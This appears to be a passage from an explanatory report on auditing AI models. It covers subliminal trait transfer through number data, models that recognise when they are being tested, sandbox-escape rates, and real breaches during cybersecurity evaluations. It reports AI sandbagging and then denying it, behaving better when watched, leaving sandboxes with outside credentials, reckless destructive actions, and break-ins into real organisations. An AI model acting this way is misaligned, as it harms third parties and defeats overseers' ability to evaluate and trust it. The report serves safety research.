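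### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The auditors described so far knew which outputs to read. In 2025 Cloud and others showed that a model's outputs can carry information about the model that no reader would notice, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than it had before training.

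A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to number questions is θ₁ + θ₂, its enthusiasm for cats is θ₁, and both parameters start at zero. Raising the teacher's enthusiasm to 1 means raising θ₁ to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student trains only to give the number answer 1. Many settings give that answer, including θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, with no enthusiasm for cats. But gradient descent from zero changes both parameters equally and stops at θ₁ = θ₂ = ½, so the student acquires half of the teacher's enthusiasm.

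Now suppose a different student's enthusiasm is θ₁ − θ₂. Training takes it to the same setting, but its enthusiasm stays at zero. Whether a student comes to like cats therefore depends on its starting parameters and how they connect the two kinds of answer, as well as on the number answers.

This fits the observation in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. However, Draganov and others found that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma models and 1.3 times as strong in Llama models. This suggests that arbitrary structure in the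 weights matters more than the meaning of the numbers.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α controls its size. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, and training all the parameters eliminated it. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

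An auditor who tested this model without its usual system prompt would have noticed almost nothing. But the fragility also means that subliminal learning is less of a threat than it first seemed, at least in the openly available models that Nief and colleagues studied. Cloud and others found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so we can't tell whether the same explanation applies to those models.

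The experiment doesn't show that anybody can recover a model's parameters from its answers. The numbers contain only a faint trace of the teacher's parameters, and normally only a closely related model responds to it. Hadley and Gultepe point out that standard checks of the training data would not find this trace. Evidence from inside the model is more promising. Minder and colleagues found evidence of cats in the activations of the cat-loving model, which Cloud and others had trained on number sequences. Hadley and Gultepe also report that the parameter changes that such data would cause in a model correlate with the change that gave the teacher its trait. Developers might therefore be able to use a model to screen its own training data.

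### Frontier models that recognise tests

The most capable commercial models have no planted behaviour that investigators can check their findings against, but they show some of the same problems. Cywiński and colleagues cite Schoen and others (2025), who documented OpenAI's o3 model deliberately doing badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denying it.

A system card is a document in which developers publish what they found out about a model before releasing it. The 2026 system cards give a lot of attention to evaluation awareness, which here means a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may express this recognition in its answer or its written reasoning, or signs of it may appear only in the model's activations.

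Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested. However, further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also tried out activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools on this model, including the kinds of tools that gave mixed results on AuditBench.

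Later models show the same gap between their outputs and what their internals suggest. *Overview*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit. The evidence for Opus 4.8 is mixed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that the model mentioned tests more often than recent models by one measure, while data from Petri suggested the opposite.

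Interventions are the most informative experiments. Fewer than 1% of ordinary audit transcripts for Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, according to a summary on the website All Things How. This suggests that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. However, Yavuz's experiments on small models showed that replacing activations can disturb behaviour regardless of what information they contain, so part of the increase might be a side effect of the suppression.

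A model's internals can also help explain why it acted badly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions could have taken them for careless mistakes. But the finding of awareness depends on the methods used to interpret activations, and nobody has an independent record of what the model "knew" to check it against.

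In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs of evaluation awareness, and a judge scored those signs from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

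cheema's forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. We need to know whether the model's choice would have been worse without this awareness, and by how much, not only that it would have been different.

The same question applies to one of the most encouraging results. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program, and most of the tasks could not be solved without leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also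 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Better recognition of tests probably can't explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it recognised a test, and otherwise left as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise about 92% of the tasks as tests to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. The 43% figure comes from different tests and a different measure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement is real unless recognition was far more common in the sandbox than in the audit.

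### A risk rating revised after real incidents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, reports that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One of the three was Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

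In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, that the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

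In this documented case, events led Anthropic to revise the conclusion it had drawn from its tests. The break-ins happened during evaluations that unexpectedly reached real systems, so the case is not a clean comparison between tests and ordinary use. Anthropic had already found some conduct of this kind in testing, and had reported reckless actions by Mythos 5 in June. The break-ins made it less confident that such conduct would cause little harm.

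Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes further cases, some from the company's everyday use of Claude. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal effects.

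None of these cases reveals a goal, because a model might break into a system for several reasons. It might wrongly believe that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, care only about completing its task, or have an aim that its developers don't know about. All three explanations fit the break-ins, but they predict different behaviour when the model knows that a system is real. Researchers who planted a behaviour themselves could look up the answer, but with a deployed model they can only vary the circumstances and compare the results, while trying to prevent the model from recognising the comparison as a test.

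Anthropic's own safety argument reflects this difficulty. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which set out the new rating, Anthropic argues that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that such context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
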